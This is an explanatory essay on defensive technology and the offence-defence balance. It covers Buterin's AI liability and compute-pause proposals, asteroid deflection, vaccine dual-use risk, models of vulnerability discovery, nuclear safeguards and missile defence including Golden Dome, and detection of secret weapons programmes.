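In his 2025 essay, Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if AI as capable as people is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, there is no time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology down. He considers two measures in response.

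He would start with liability, so that people could sue over the harm an AI causes. He prefers to hold users responsible, because they decide what the AI does. But many users could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he accepts that the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service should be liable too. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a disaster, which would give every hospital, laboratory and data centre a financial reason to improve its security.

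If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would authorize either all such chips or none, so that no government could quietly exempt its own army.

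Buterin calls both measures stopgaps. He thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. The emergency switch also fits awkwardly with his suspicion of central power. In the 2024 interview, he warned that many groups would try to seize the machinery needed to pause AI. The all-or-nothing design limits favouritism, but anyone who gained control of one of the three bodies could still shut down the world's industrial AI. Even so, he recommends both halves of Bostrom's 2002 proposal, which are to speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones.

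### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, discussed proposals to use nuclear explosions to deflect threatening asteroids. This seemingly benign defence is hard to develop without also developing a danger, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it.

Sagan and Ostro estimated that asteroids cause a global catastrophe about once in 500,000 years. Even a perfect deflection system would therefore increase the total danger if it raised the chance of someone steering an asteroid into the Earth by more than one in 500,000 per year. They thought the risk of misuse was probably much higher than the natural risk, and cited Hitler's 1945 orders to destroy Germany as evidence that not every leader would be deterred by damage to his own country.

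Even looking for asteroids could help an attacker. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit, out of a total that was probably about 2,000. Only about one of the known asteroids per century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into the Earth. Finding them all would raise that to about one every five years.

Sagan and Ostro still supported the search, which would cost about $300 million. It would probably give decades of warning, enough time to build a deflection system after a real threat was found. Waiting would therefore reduce safety very little, while building the system early would make it available for misuse. Comets from the outer solar system were an exception because they might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought the world could not afford a defence against them.

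Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that defence is easier than attack, because a defender can push an asteroid almost anywhere while an attacker has to hit one planet. An asteroid would also be a poor weapon because it would take months or longer to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and it might devastate the attacker's own country. People who want to kill everyone would find engineered diseases much cheaper.

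This makes deliberate impacts look less likely than Sagan and Ostro feared, at least until people settle other planets. But one part of the reply, that defenders could push the asteroid away again, works only if they have a deflection system ready. So waiting is safest if every country that could build one waits.

Astronomers have since found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of these is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The search has reduced the estimated danger without anyone having to build a nuclear deflection system. This is a good precedent for funding detection first and building the dual-use part of a defence only when it is clearly needed.

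### How much does a defence share with attack?

Air filters are much easier to improve without also advancing dangerous technology. Their designers do not need to know how to make a virus, and the filters remove both old and new germs. An attacker could at most use one to protect himself while he works. The same is true of far-UVC lamps, which kill germs in indoor air with ultraviolet light that appears to be safe for people. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers can also be developed fairly safely. Engineers can install it before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes, and the encryption does not help anyone build such a computer.

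Some vaccines use a modified virus to carry genetic instructions into the body. Sandbrink and Koblentz (2021), in *Biosecurity Risks Associated With Vaccine Platform Technologies*, warn that research on these vaccines can reveal how to get an engineered virus past people's existing immunity. It also trains more people to engineer viruses. Sandbrink and Koblentz see much less risk in RNA vaccines, which deliver the instructions without a virus. A funder who wants faster vaccines can reduce the danger by choosing one design over another. Choosing a safer design is harder for a tool that finds software flaws, because the tool gives attackers and defenders the same information.

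Research on a defence can be worthwhile even if some of its results also help attackers. In the earlier example, the danger is ten years away and its countermeasure thirty. Suppose a research programme brings the countermeasure forward by ten years but also brings the danger forward by four. The period of exposure falls from twenty years to fourteen. The programme would lengthen it only if it sped up the danger by more years than the countermeasure. But if attackers would never have discovered the method of attack themselves, the programme creates the danger it was meant to prevent.

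### Can anyone tell in advance?

People have often misjudged what an invention would do. When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, so he published it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg, who tells both stories, wonders what hope anyone else has of foreseeing such uses if Cold War censors missed this one.

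Nielsen adds that it is hard even to say which technologies count as defensive. Many nuclear-armed countries describe their weapons as defensive. A government could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, but that would not make the vaccine a weapon.

Buterin replies that unclear cases do not refute the principle, just as disputes about what freedom means are no reason to give up on it. Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining features. Before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell it would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually, since people can learn from earlier versions.

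This is enough to justify favouring air filters over experiments that make viruses more contagious. It gives much less guidance on general-purpose technologies such as AI, whose effects are mixed and indirect. Sandberg acknowledges that his method is less likely to work for them.

### Who pays for protection?

Companies underinvest in protection because most of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it. An air filter in a train carriage protects the passengers' families and colleagues as well as the passengers. Nielsen notes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. He objects that d/acc appeals to developers' values without saying how to make safety more profitable.

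Buterin's later liability proposal is a partial answer, because it makes poor security expensive. He also wants better ways to fund public goods (things that benefit everyone, including people who don't pay for them). One is quadratic funding, in which a central pool adds to private donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives up to $10,000, but if one person gives $100, it receives only $100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential work gets nothing.

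Governments could speed up protective technologies by paying for them. In the interview, Buterin estimates that many neglected defences against disease would need at most $5 billion of public money and no coercion. That is less than 0.01% of the world's yearly output.

The timing of this spending may matter more as AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will speed up research that computers can do by reasoning or simulation more than research that depends on drug trials and other slow experiments. The paper therefore recommends acting as soon as possible to install far-UVC lamps, stockpile protective equipment and build systems to track new pathogens. These defences mostly need money, factories and installers, so there is little reason to wait for further discoveries.

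### Defences that alarm rivals

A defence can make war more likely if it protects only its owner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a truly effective missile shield, which would let its owner safely strike first and could tempt rivals to attack before the shield was ready.

Some biological defences could have the same effect. A country that secretly vaccinated its own people against a virus could release that virus with less fear of the consequences. If it published the vaccine and helped others make it, it would lose that advantage. Open-sourcing defences, as Buterin insists on doing, therefore has a military benefit as well as a democratic one. But openness is riskier when the knowledge behind a defence also helps attackers.

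### Dangers that d/acc leaves out

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defensive acceleration can protect a world in which many people have access to powerful AI, because it would have to work in every relevant domain. If there were five domains, each with an independent 90% chance of getting an adequate defence, the chance of covering all five would be only 59%. Small drones may be hard to defend against. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth could fit inside a large aircraft hangar, and swarms currently cost much less to build than to stop.

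Nielsen's main reservation about d/acc is that there may be what he calls "recipes for ruin", which resemble Bostrom's easy nukes. He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist. If some do, he thinks the only workable protection is not to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* offers some hope even if nobody can separate protective from dangerous research. It assumes that large organisations defend society with the latest technology, while small groups attack with technology that is T years old. If science grows at a rate of g a year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a delay of twenty years, doubling the growth rate from 2% to 4% would take the defenders' technology from about 1.5 times as advanced as the attackers' to about 2.2 times. Under these assumptions, faster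 science overall would favour defence, even if most discoveries were more useful for attack.

The advantage disappears if the attacker is a state, which can also use the latest technology. AI could also shrink the advantage by giving small groups some new capabilities immediately. If they got half of the capabilities they now lack, the lead at 4% growth would fall from 2.2 times to about 1.4 times. If they got all of them, there would be no lead, however fast science advanced.

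## When attack and defence both improve, who gains?

Even if attackers and defenders got the same technology at the same time and improved it equally fast, either side could gain. Which side gains depends on how many weak points the defender has already covered and how long people take to put a new defence in place.

### Attack and defence between states

The political scientist Robert Jervis laid the foundations of offence–defence theory in a 1978 article on the *security dilemma*, which arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel threatened. He argued that the dilemma gets worse when attack is easier than defence, because states then fear each other more and have more reason to strike first. As Garfinkel and Dafoe recount in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Jervis described the ease of attack both by what each side gets for its investment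 and by the advantage of moving first.

Most later writers kept only the first meaning. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a $1 million defence, the balance is 3:1.

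Scholars disagree about how the offence-defence balance affects the risk of war. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. In a 1997 draft, *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, James Fearon argues that the effects of changing military technology suggest the reverse. One possible reason is that strong offence makes the outcome of a war harder to predict, which deters cautious leaders from starting one. In the two-state model of *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires large arsenals and the wars that still break out are big.

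The balance between attack and defence is also specific to a particular conflict. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a forum essay critical of relying on defensive technology, describes a hypothetical country that walls itself off against invasion. A hostile neighbour has a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The wall stops an invasion, but it also keeps the disease from spreading back, which removes the neighbour's reason not to use the weapon.

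### Why attackers can gain first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that $6 million of attack need not offset $2 million of defence, even if $3 million offsets $1 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk round it, so a defender who doubles the spending and finishes the wall gets much more than twice the protection. France's Maginot Line stopped short of the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through Belgium in 1940.

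Their clearest example is a program with N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and patches D, both at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, few will be the same, and the attacker has 9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds 50, the attacker averages 25. If each finds 90, the average falls back to 9, and if both find all 100, the attacker has none. Doubling the number each side finds from 25 to 50 therefore helps the attacker, but doubling it again to 100 makes the program safe.

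Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. At first, extra effort helps the attacker find gaps, because the defender has covered so little. Once the defender has filled every gap, further effort gives the attacker nothing new. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where an attacker can mass troops at a few points while the defender has to spread its troops along a whole front.

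In the model, better technology has the same effect as more effort. If AI makes both sides ten times better at finding flaws, each can search ten times as much of the program. Defenders would gain sooner if everyone's tools tended to find the same flaws, because defenders can patch the flaws that both sides find.

### Where defence may never catch up

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that growth on both sides eventually favours defence if a fully defended point is safe, the defender can cover every point, and an attacker who fails at every point does little harm overall. Defence can also gain in the end without meeting all these conditions, but this is not assured. They think missile attacks on a warship fail the second condition. Suppose the ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, 2 missiles get through if the attacker fires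 10, and 20 get through if it fires 100. The ship cannot fill the space around it with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker, even ignoring the cost of the missiles. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but nobody has shown that they could fill the air around a target.

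Biology may not meet the first condition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable system might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. If no cure exists, spending more on the search does not protect anyone.

The software example has weaknesses too. It assumes nobody adds new flaws, but programmers write new code every day, so defenders get ahead only if they find flaws faster than programmers create them. The scaling result is also relevant in practice only if companies invest in security, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes. Large technology firms do, but many of their customers also run their own software, which nobody else will fix.

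AI may also help attackers undo defences that are already in place. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps each side. Before either side has invested, the comparison depends only on how much AI strengthens attacks and how well defensive AI works. Once defenders have invested, it also depends on how much the attacker's AI weakens their existing protection. Measurements from the start of such a race could therefore understate the attacker's later advantage.

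### What tilts the balance

An attacker who needs only one success is much harder to stop than one who needs many. In the software example, suppose each side finds 99 of the 100 flaws. The attacker then has a 99% chance of knowing the one flaw the defender missed. Falling from 25 usable flaws to one is a serious setback for a criminal who wants many ways into many systems, but it makes almost no difference to someone who needs a single way into a power station. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues on these grounds that AI often favours attackers of critical infrastructure. The odds favour the defender when an attacker has to succeed several times in a row. Three independent layers of defence that each stop 90% of attempts let through only one in a thousand.

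The relative cost of each extra attack and each extra defence matters more than the value of the target. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, an essay by the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok, considers drones costing $10,000 that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would pay for any defence that cost less than its carriers, so large losses are less likely when a defence exists. But the attacker can also buy more drones. If every additional $10,000 swarm forced the navy to spend another $1 million, an attacker with $100 million could make it spend $10 billion, the full value of the carrier.

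Defence gets more expensive as the number of places to protect grows. An attacker who can choose among a thousand water plants needs to prepare for only one, while the defender must guard them all or learn which one the attacker has chosen. Some defences avoid this problem because they are easy to copy. For example, a software company can send the same patch to every customer, although each customer still has to install it.

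Finally, it matters who moves first. Glaser and Kaufmann treat this separately from cost, but the two interact when either side could be the attacker. In one of the forum essay's examples, a country would have to spend three times as much as its rival to attack successfully but six times as much to defend itself, so it would rather attack, despite its rival's strong defences. With a new kind of weapon, the attacker usually moves first, because the defender has to discover the threat before designing a specific response.

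### The cost of a slow response

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of that delay. Suppose that two new threats appear each year, and that a defence against each takes one year to invent and two more to deploy. The number of threats without a deployed defence at any time is the arrival rate multiplied by the three-year delay, which is 2 × 3 = 6.

| What speeds up | New threats per year | Years each stays open | Unprotected threats |
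|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 |
| All invention, twice as fast | 4 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 10 |
| All invention and deployment, twice as fast | 4 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 6 |
| Deployment only, twice as fast | 2 | 1 + 2/2 = 2 | 4 |

When invention speeds up, threats arrive more often and research on defences takes less time, so the number of threats awaiting research stays the same. But factories, regulators and installers still take two years to deploy each defence, so doubling the speed of invention doubles the number of threats awaiting deployment. If invention went ten times as fast, 42 threats would be open at once. Making deployment ten times as fast too would only bring the number back to 6. Getting below 6 requires an improvement that helps defence alone.

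The number of open threats determines the risk in a given year, but not the total risk. If there are only twenty threats to discover, they add up to 60 years of exposure at the original pace and 50 when invention is twice as fast, because each stays open for slightly less time. Faster invention is then safer overall, which fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for hurrying through a dangerous period. But if new threats never run out, the danger stays at the higher level. Many simultaneous threats could also overwhelm the people who deploy defences, so that each defence takes longer.

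Military planners already worry about this kind of mismatch. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, write that defence planning has depended on the pace of building defences matching the pace of scientific progress. They expect AI to upset that balance. They calculate that, at the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the hardest protein structures would not have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. By contrast, the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. All three have ties to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and want more investment in such laboratories, but the long construction times are on public record.

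Deploying defences before a threat appears can cut the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses resilience, a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Its examples for biological attacks include screening of DNA orders, networks that detect outbreaks early, stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics, and stronger international rules. A stockpile completes part of the deployment in advance, provided it contains something that works against the new germ.

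Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI, and call current efforts uneven and largely untested. They also consider known funding small compared with investment in AI. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, while a British government grant programme for AI resilience offers up to £4 million in total.

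### Has the balance ever shifted much?

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks people who worry about new weapons overlook a reassuring record. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied enormously since 1400, but with almost no long-term trend, despite the arrival of tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers taking over the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. He suggests the balance is stable because attackers must also defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

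War deaths are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence, as the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe argues in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* (2024). Strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders, and millions died in the stalemate. A 2021 article from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, describes the balance in warfare as constantly shifting. Cannon, for example, ended the advantage castles had given defenders.

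O'Keefe adds that a temporary advantage can be enough to conquer a people, who gain nothing if their conqueror later meets an equal. He also observes that the worst wars since 1600 have killed a growing share of the world's population, though a reader replies that this may be because modern wars involve more of the world at once.

Bengio and colleagues cite *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and others at the research organisation RAND. It suggests that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This can be true despite the record of biological attacks, because the record shows how often people have tried and succeeded, not how hard an attack would be to carry out or stop. Cheap sequencing is also a weak test of the balance, because reading a virus's genome is much easier than building a new virus and spreading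 it.

Tabarrok's explanation for stability is also weakest for biological attacks. Commenters on his essay point out that someone who wants to kill everyone with a pathogen has nothing to defend. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that every new weapon will transform conflict between states, which have territory and people to lose, but it is much less relevant to a lone attacker with a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues regard the overall balance between offensive and defensive AI as uncertain.

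## Did technical countermeasures make nuclear weapons less dangerous?

Nuclear-armed states have territory and people to lose, and they have spent eight decades looking for protection against each other's arsenals and accidents with their own. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some of the inventions from this search probably helped, but others gave both superpowers a reason to build thousands more warheads.

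### Locks, submarines and satellites

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, sometimes guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons, called *permissive action links* (PALs), which prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the correct codes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a PAL needs two codes at about the same time, so that nobody can arm a weapon alone. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, lists enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops among those a PAL should stop, but says the original worry was the allies.

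Other devices protect against accidents. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes explosives that are hard to set off by mistake and bomb cores that resist fire. An accident in January 1961 showed why such protection was needed. A B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board, and a government engineer later concluded that one simple switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

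Locks protect only if people use them properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeroes. According to American Military University, the aim was to save time in a war. The US Air Force has denied Blair's account, but commanders did have a motive to make the locks easy to open, because locks can delay an authorised launch.

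Submarines reduced a different danger, the safe first strike that Bostrom describes. The first American submarine with nuclear missiles went on patrol in 1960. Because submarines could still retaliate days after an attack, they also gave leaders less reason to launch in a hurry.

That protection lasts only while submarines stay hidden. Generous and colleagues list finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles among the problems AI could tackle cheaply, by trying thousands of ideas and checking which ones work.

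Satellites made it harder to hide weapons on land. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. American spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Satellites later let each superpower count the other's missiles without sending inspectors, and in their 1972 arms treaties both promised not to interfere with this monitoring. But the photographs also showed military planners where to aim.

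### How missile defence multiplied warheads

In the 1960s both superpowers developed interceptors that would destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions, and the Soviet Union began building a ring of them around Moscow. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, announced a thin defence against China. He used much of the same speech to argue that a larger defence against the Soviet Union would fail, because the Soviets would add enough warheads to overwhelm it.

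The United States was already developing missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a different target, known as MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). They were meant to overcome Soviet defences and to cover more targets. The first went into service in 1970, and Soviet MIRVs followed a few years later.

MIRVs made a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would use up its whole force to destroy half of the other side's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve.

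The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975 and shut it down within months. But the MIRVs that defences had helped to justify remained after most of the defences were gone. A separate agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, and the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

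In March 1983 President Reagan proposed a much more ambitious shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His adviser Paul Nitze said it should be deployed only if it could survive an attack on itself and if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles needed to defeat the addition. No design met these conditions. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the programme to laboratories and Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped this demand to get a treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two men signed in 1987. The United States later gave up on interceptors in space because of technical and political difficulties, according to *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources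 say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and built a small missile defence against countries such as North Korea, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater nuclear drone and a hypersonic glider, which he described as a response to the American withdrawal.

### Why a leaky shield alarms rivals

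Rivals object even to a missile shield that could never stop a full attack, because it is most useful to a country that attacks first, even if its owner has no such plan. Suppose country A can intercept 30 warheads and country B has 300. If B strikes first with everything, 270 get through, and the shield makes little difference. But if A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's weapons, B can retaliate with only 30, and the shield may stop them all.

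B can respond by building more missiles, which restores its ability to retaliate, or by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, which makes an accidental war more likely. The shield is less threatening if much of B's force is in submarines, because A then can't expect to destroy 90% of it.

Supporters point out that limited defences could stop a single accidental launch or a small attack by North Korea, and that they leave any attacker unsure which warheads would get through. These are real benefits, but whether they outweigh the dangers depends on how rivals react.

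### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered a new national missile shield in January 2025, soon renamed Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part is a network of armed satellites that would hit missiles in the first three to five minutes of flight. To be close enough, the satellites must orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where thin air drags them down within about five years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). At any given moment, most of them would also be too far from a launch to intercept it.

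The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) therefore estimates that stopping ten long-range missiles launched almost together would take 7,800 satellites. Replacing worn-out satellites alone would cost about $34 billion a year. CBO puts the cost of the space layer at $743 billion over twenty years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. That is about $74 billion for each missile it could stop. If the cost grows in proportion to the size of the attack, the design fails Nitze's second condition by a wide margin, because an eleventh missile would cost an attacker far less than $74 billion.

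CBO estimates that the whole system would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years, but calls the design it priced "one illustrative approach", according to PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). The Pentagon has kept most of its own design secret and expects to spend $185 billion over ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says outside estimates are based on wrong assumptions about it.

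Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion for 2026. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $17.1 billion through a special budget bill, which Congress has yet to pass, and only $398 million through the ordinary budget. In November 2026 Senate appropriators criticised this arrangement and proposed adding $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). They also asked for an independent cost estimate. The programme's deputy director said the current stopgap budget did not worry her. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* reports that the White House has nevertheless asked Congress to allow another $5 billion under it.

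The Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035. It has tested the command software several times, and SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in August 2026 (Mullick, *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests*, 2026). Twelve companies have contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop space-based interceptors, which the Space Force hopes to test in 2028. The interceptor constellation does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

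Russia has responded mainly with diplomacy. In October 2026 Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, told the UN General Assembly that Golden Dome was evidence of aggressive American aims in space (Vesti.ru, *МИД*, 2026). On 4 December the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said American weapons tests were bringing the world closer to a dangerous point of no return and called for negotiations (Vesti.ru, *Захарова назвала деструктивными испытания оружия США в космосе*, 2026).

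China appears to be developing the same kind of weapon. In late October 2026 its satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Nobody outside China has established whether it hit. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the tracking company LeoLabs saw small changes in the satellite's behaviour, but not enough to link them to a weapons test. Shiyan-33 went into orbit in March 2026, so its development may well have begun before Trump's order, and the timing does not prove that Golden Dome provoked the test.

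An interceptor that can hit a missile might also hit a satellite. American officials worry about their communications and navigation satellites for this reason, and Russia and China could worry about theirs. Such weapons could also threaten the satellites used to warn of attacks and verify compliance with treaties.

CBO concludes that Golden Dome could engage a small attack but "would be overwhelmed by a full-scale attack" from Russia or China. It warns that the shield might deter small attacks but encourage large ones, and that its overall effect depends on how adversaries see it.

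### Three false alarms

Warning systems are also countermeasures, because they make a surprise attack harder. But leaders can start a war by mistake if they act on a false warning. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip put wrong digits into the count of incoming missiles, and American bomber crews started their engines. In both cases, officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no sign of an attack.

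On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

Adding sensors does not automatically remove this danger. Suppose two independent sensors each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given night. If either can trigger an alert, the chance of a false alert is about 2%. If an alert requires both, the chance falls to 0.01%, but the system is more likely to miss a real attack. A country that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of an attack will find it hard to accept that risk. Submarines make it easier to wait for confirmation.

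### When another safeguard adds danger

In his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, a study of American nuclear accidents and false alarms, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra safeguards can make a complicated system less safe. One of his cases is the radar station at Thule in Greenland, which was built to detect Soviet missiles. To find out quickly if an attack had destroyed the station, the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 with hydrogen bombs flying nearby. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board, and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base, but its nuclear weapons did not detonate. If the plane had hit the station and a bomb had gone off, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft, just as it would in a Soviet attack.

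In a 2004 paper on guarding nuclear facilities, Sagan gives further reasons for caution. A single failure can disable several safeguards at once, and one of the extra guards may be a thief. People may also relax because they expect a colleague to catch the problem, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected, as mine owners did with the safety lamp.

Adding guards can eventually increase the risk of theft. Suppose an outsider tries to steal a bomb. Each guard has a 90% chance of stopping the outsider, independently of the others, but also a 0.1% chance of being a thief. The total risk is about 10% with one guard, 1.2% with two and 0.40% with three. With four it rises to 0.41%, because the fourth guard adds slightly more risk from inside than he removes from outside.

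Sagan argues against assuming that each added safeguard automatically multiplies the protection. The benefit depends on whether safeguards fail independently and what new accidents they make possible. He doesn't conclude that all backups are harmful, and independent sensors did expose the American false alarms.

### Can detection keep up with secret weapons programmes?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, partly because producing the material for them takes large plants that satellites and inspectors can find. Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes" would require no such plants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) ask what happens if AI and other technologies make real programmes easier to hide. They note that detection has mostly improved in jumps after a crisis, as when inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret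 programme in 1991.

One model describes a race between the ability to hide a nuclear programme, which starts with a score of 20, and the ability to detect it, which starts at 50. The hiding score grows quickly at first, then levels off towards 120. With ordinary investment, detection gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. With heavy investment, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and detectors also become better at telling real signs from false ones.

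The table shows the expected number of secret attempts that escape detection over ten years. How long detection stays ahead follows from the model's equations.

| Initial doubling time of hiding ability | Detection leads, ordinary investment | Undetected attempts | Detection leads, heavy investment | Undetected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.3 years | 0.17 | All ten years | 0.00 |
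| 25 months | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 7.2 years | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 1.4 years | 0.39 |

These figures are averages, not probabilities. An average of 0.39 undetected attempts means a 32% chance of at least one. In the scenario where hiding improves fastest, heavy investment keeps detection ahead for only about four more months, so it hardly changes the result. Allison and Herzog find that when hiding improves this quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size does.

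The results depend heavily on assumed values that nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog suppose that about ten capable countries each have a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, which amounts to one attempt every twenty years among them. They also assume that a programme always faces at least a 10% chance of discovery. In another version, where countries try more often once hiding becomes easy, the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenario rises to 1.44 with ordinary investment and 0.90 with heavy investment.

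Much of the model's outcome depends on the assumption that faster AI progress speeds up hiding but doesn't make the detection upgrades any larger. Allison and Herzog's reason for this is that companies improve general-purpose AI quickly while inspection agencies adopt new tools slowly. If agencies could adopt AI as fast as companies improve it, heavy investment might work in the fastest scenario too.

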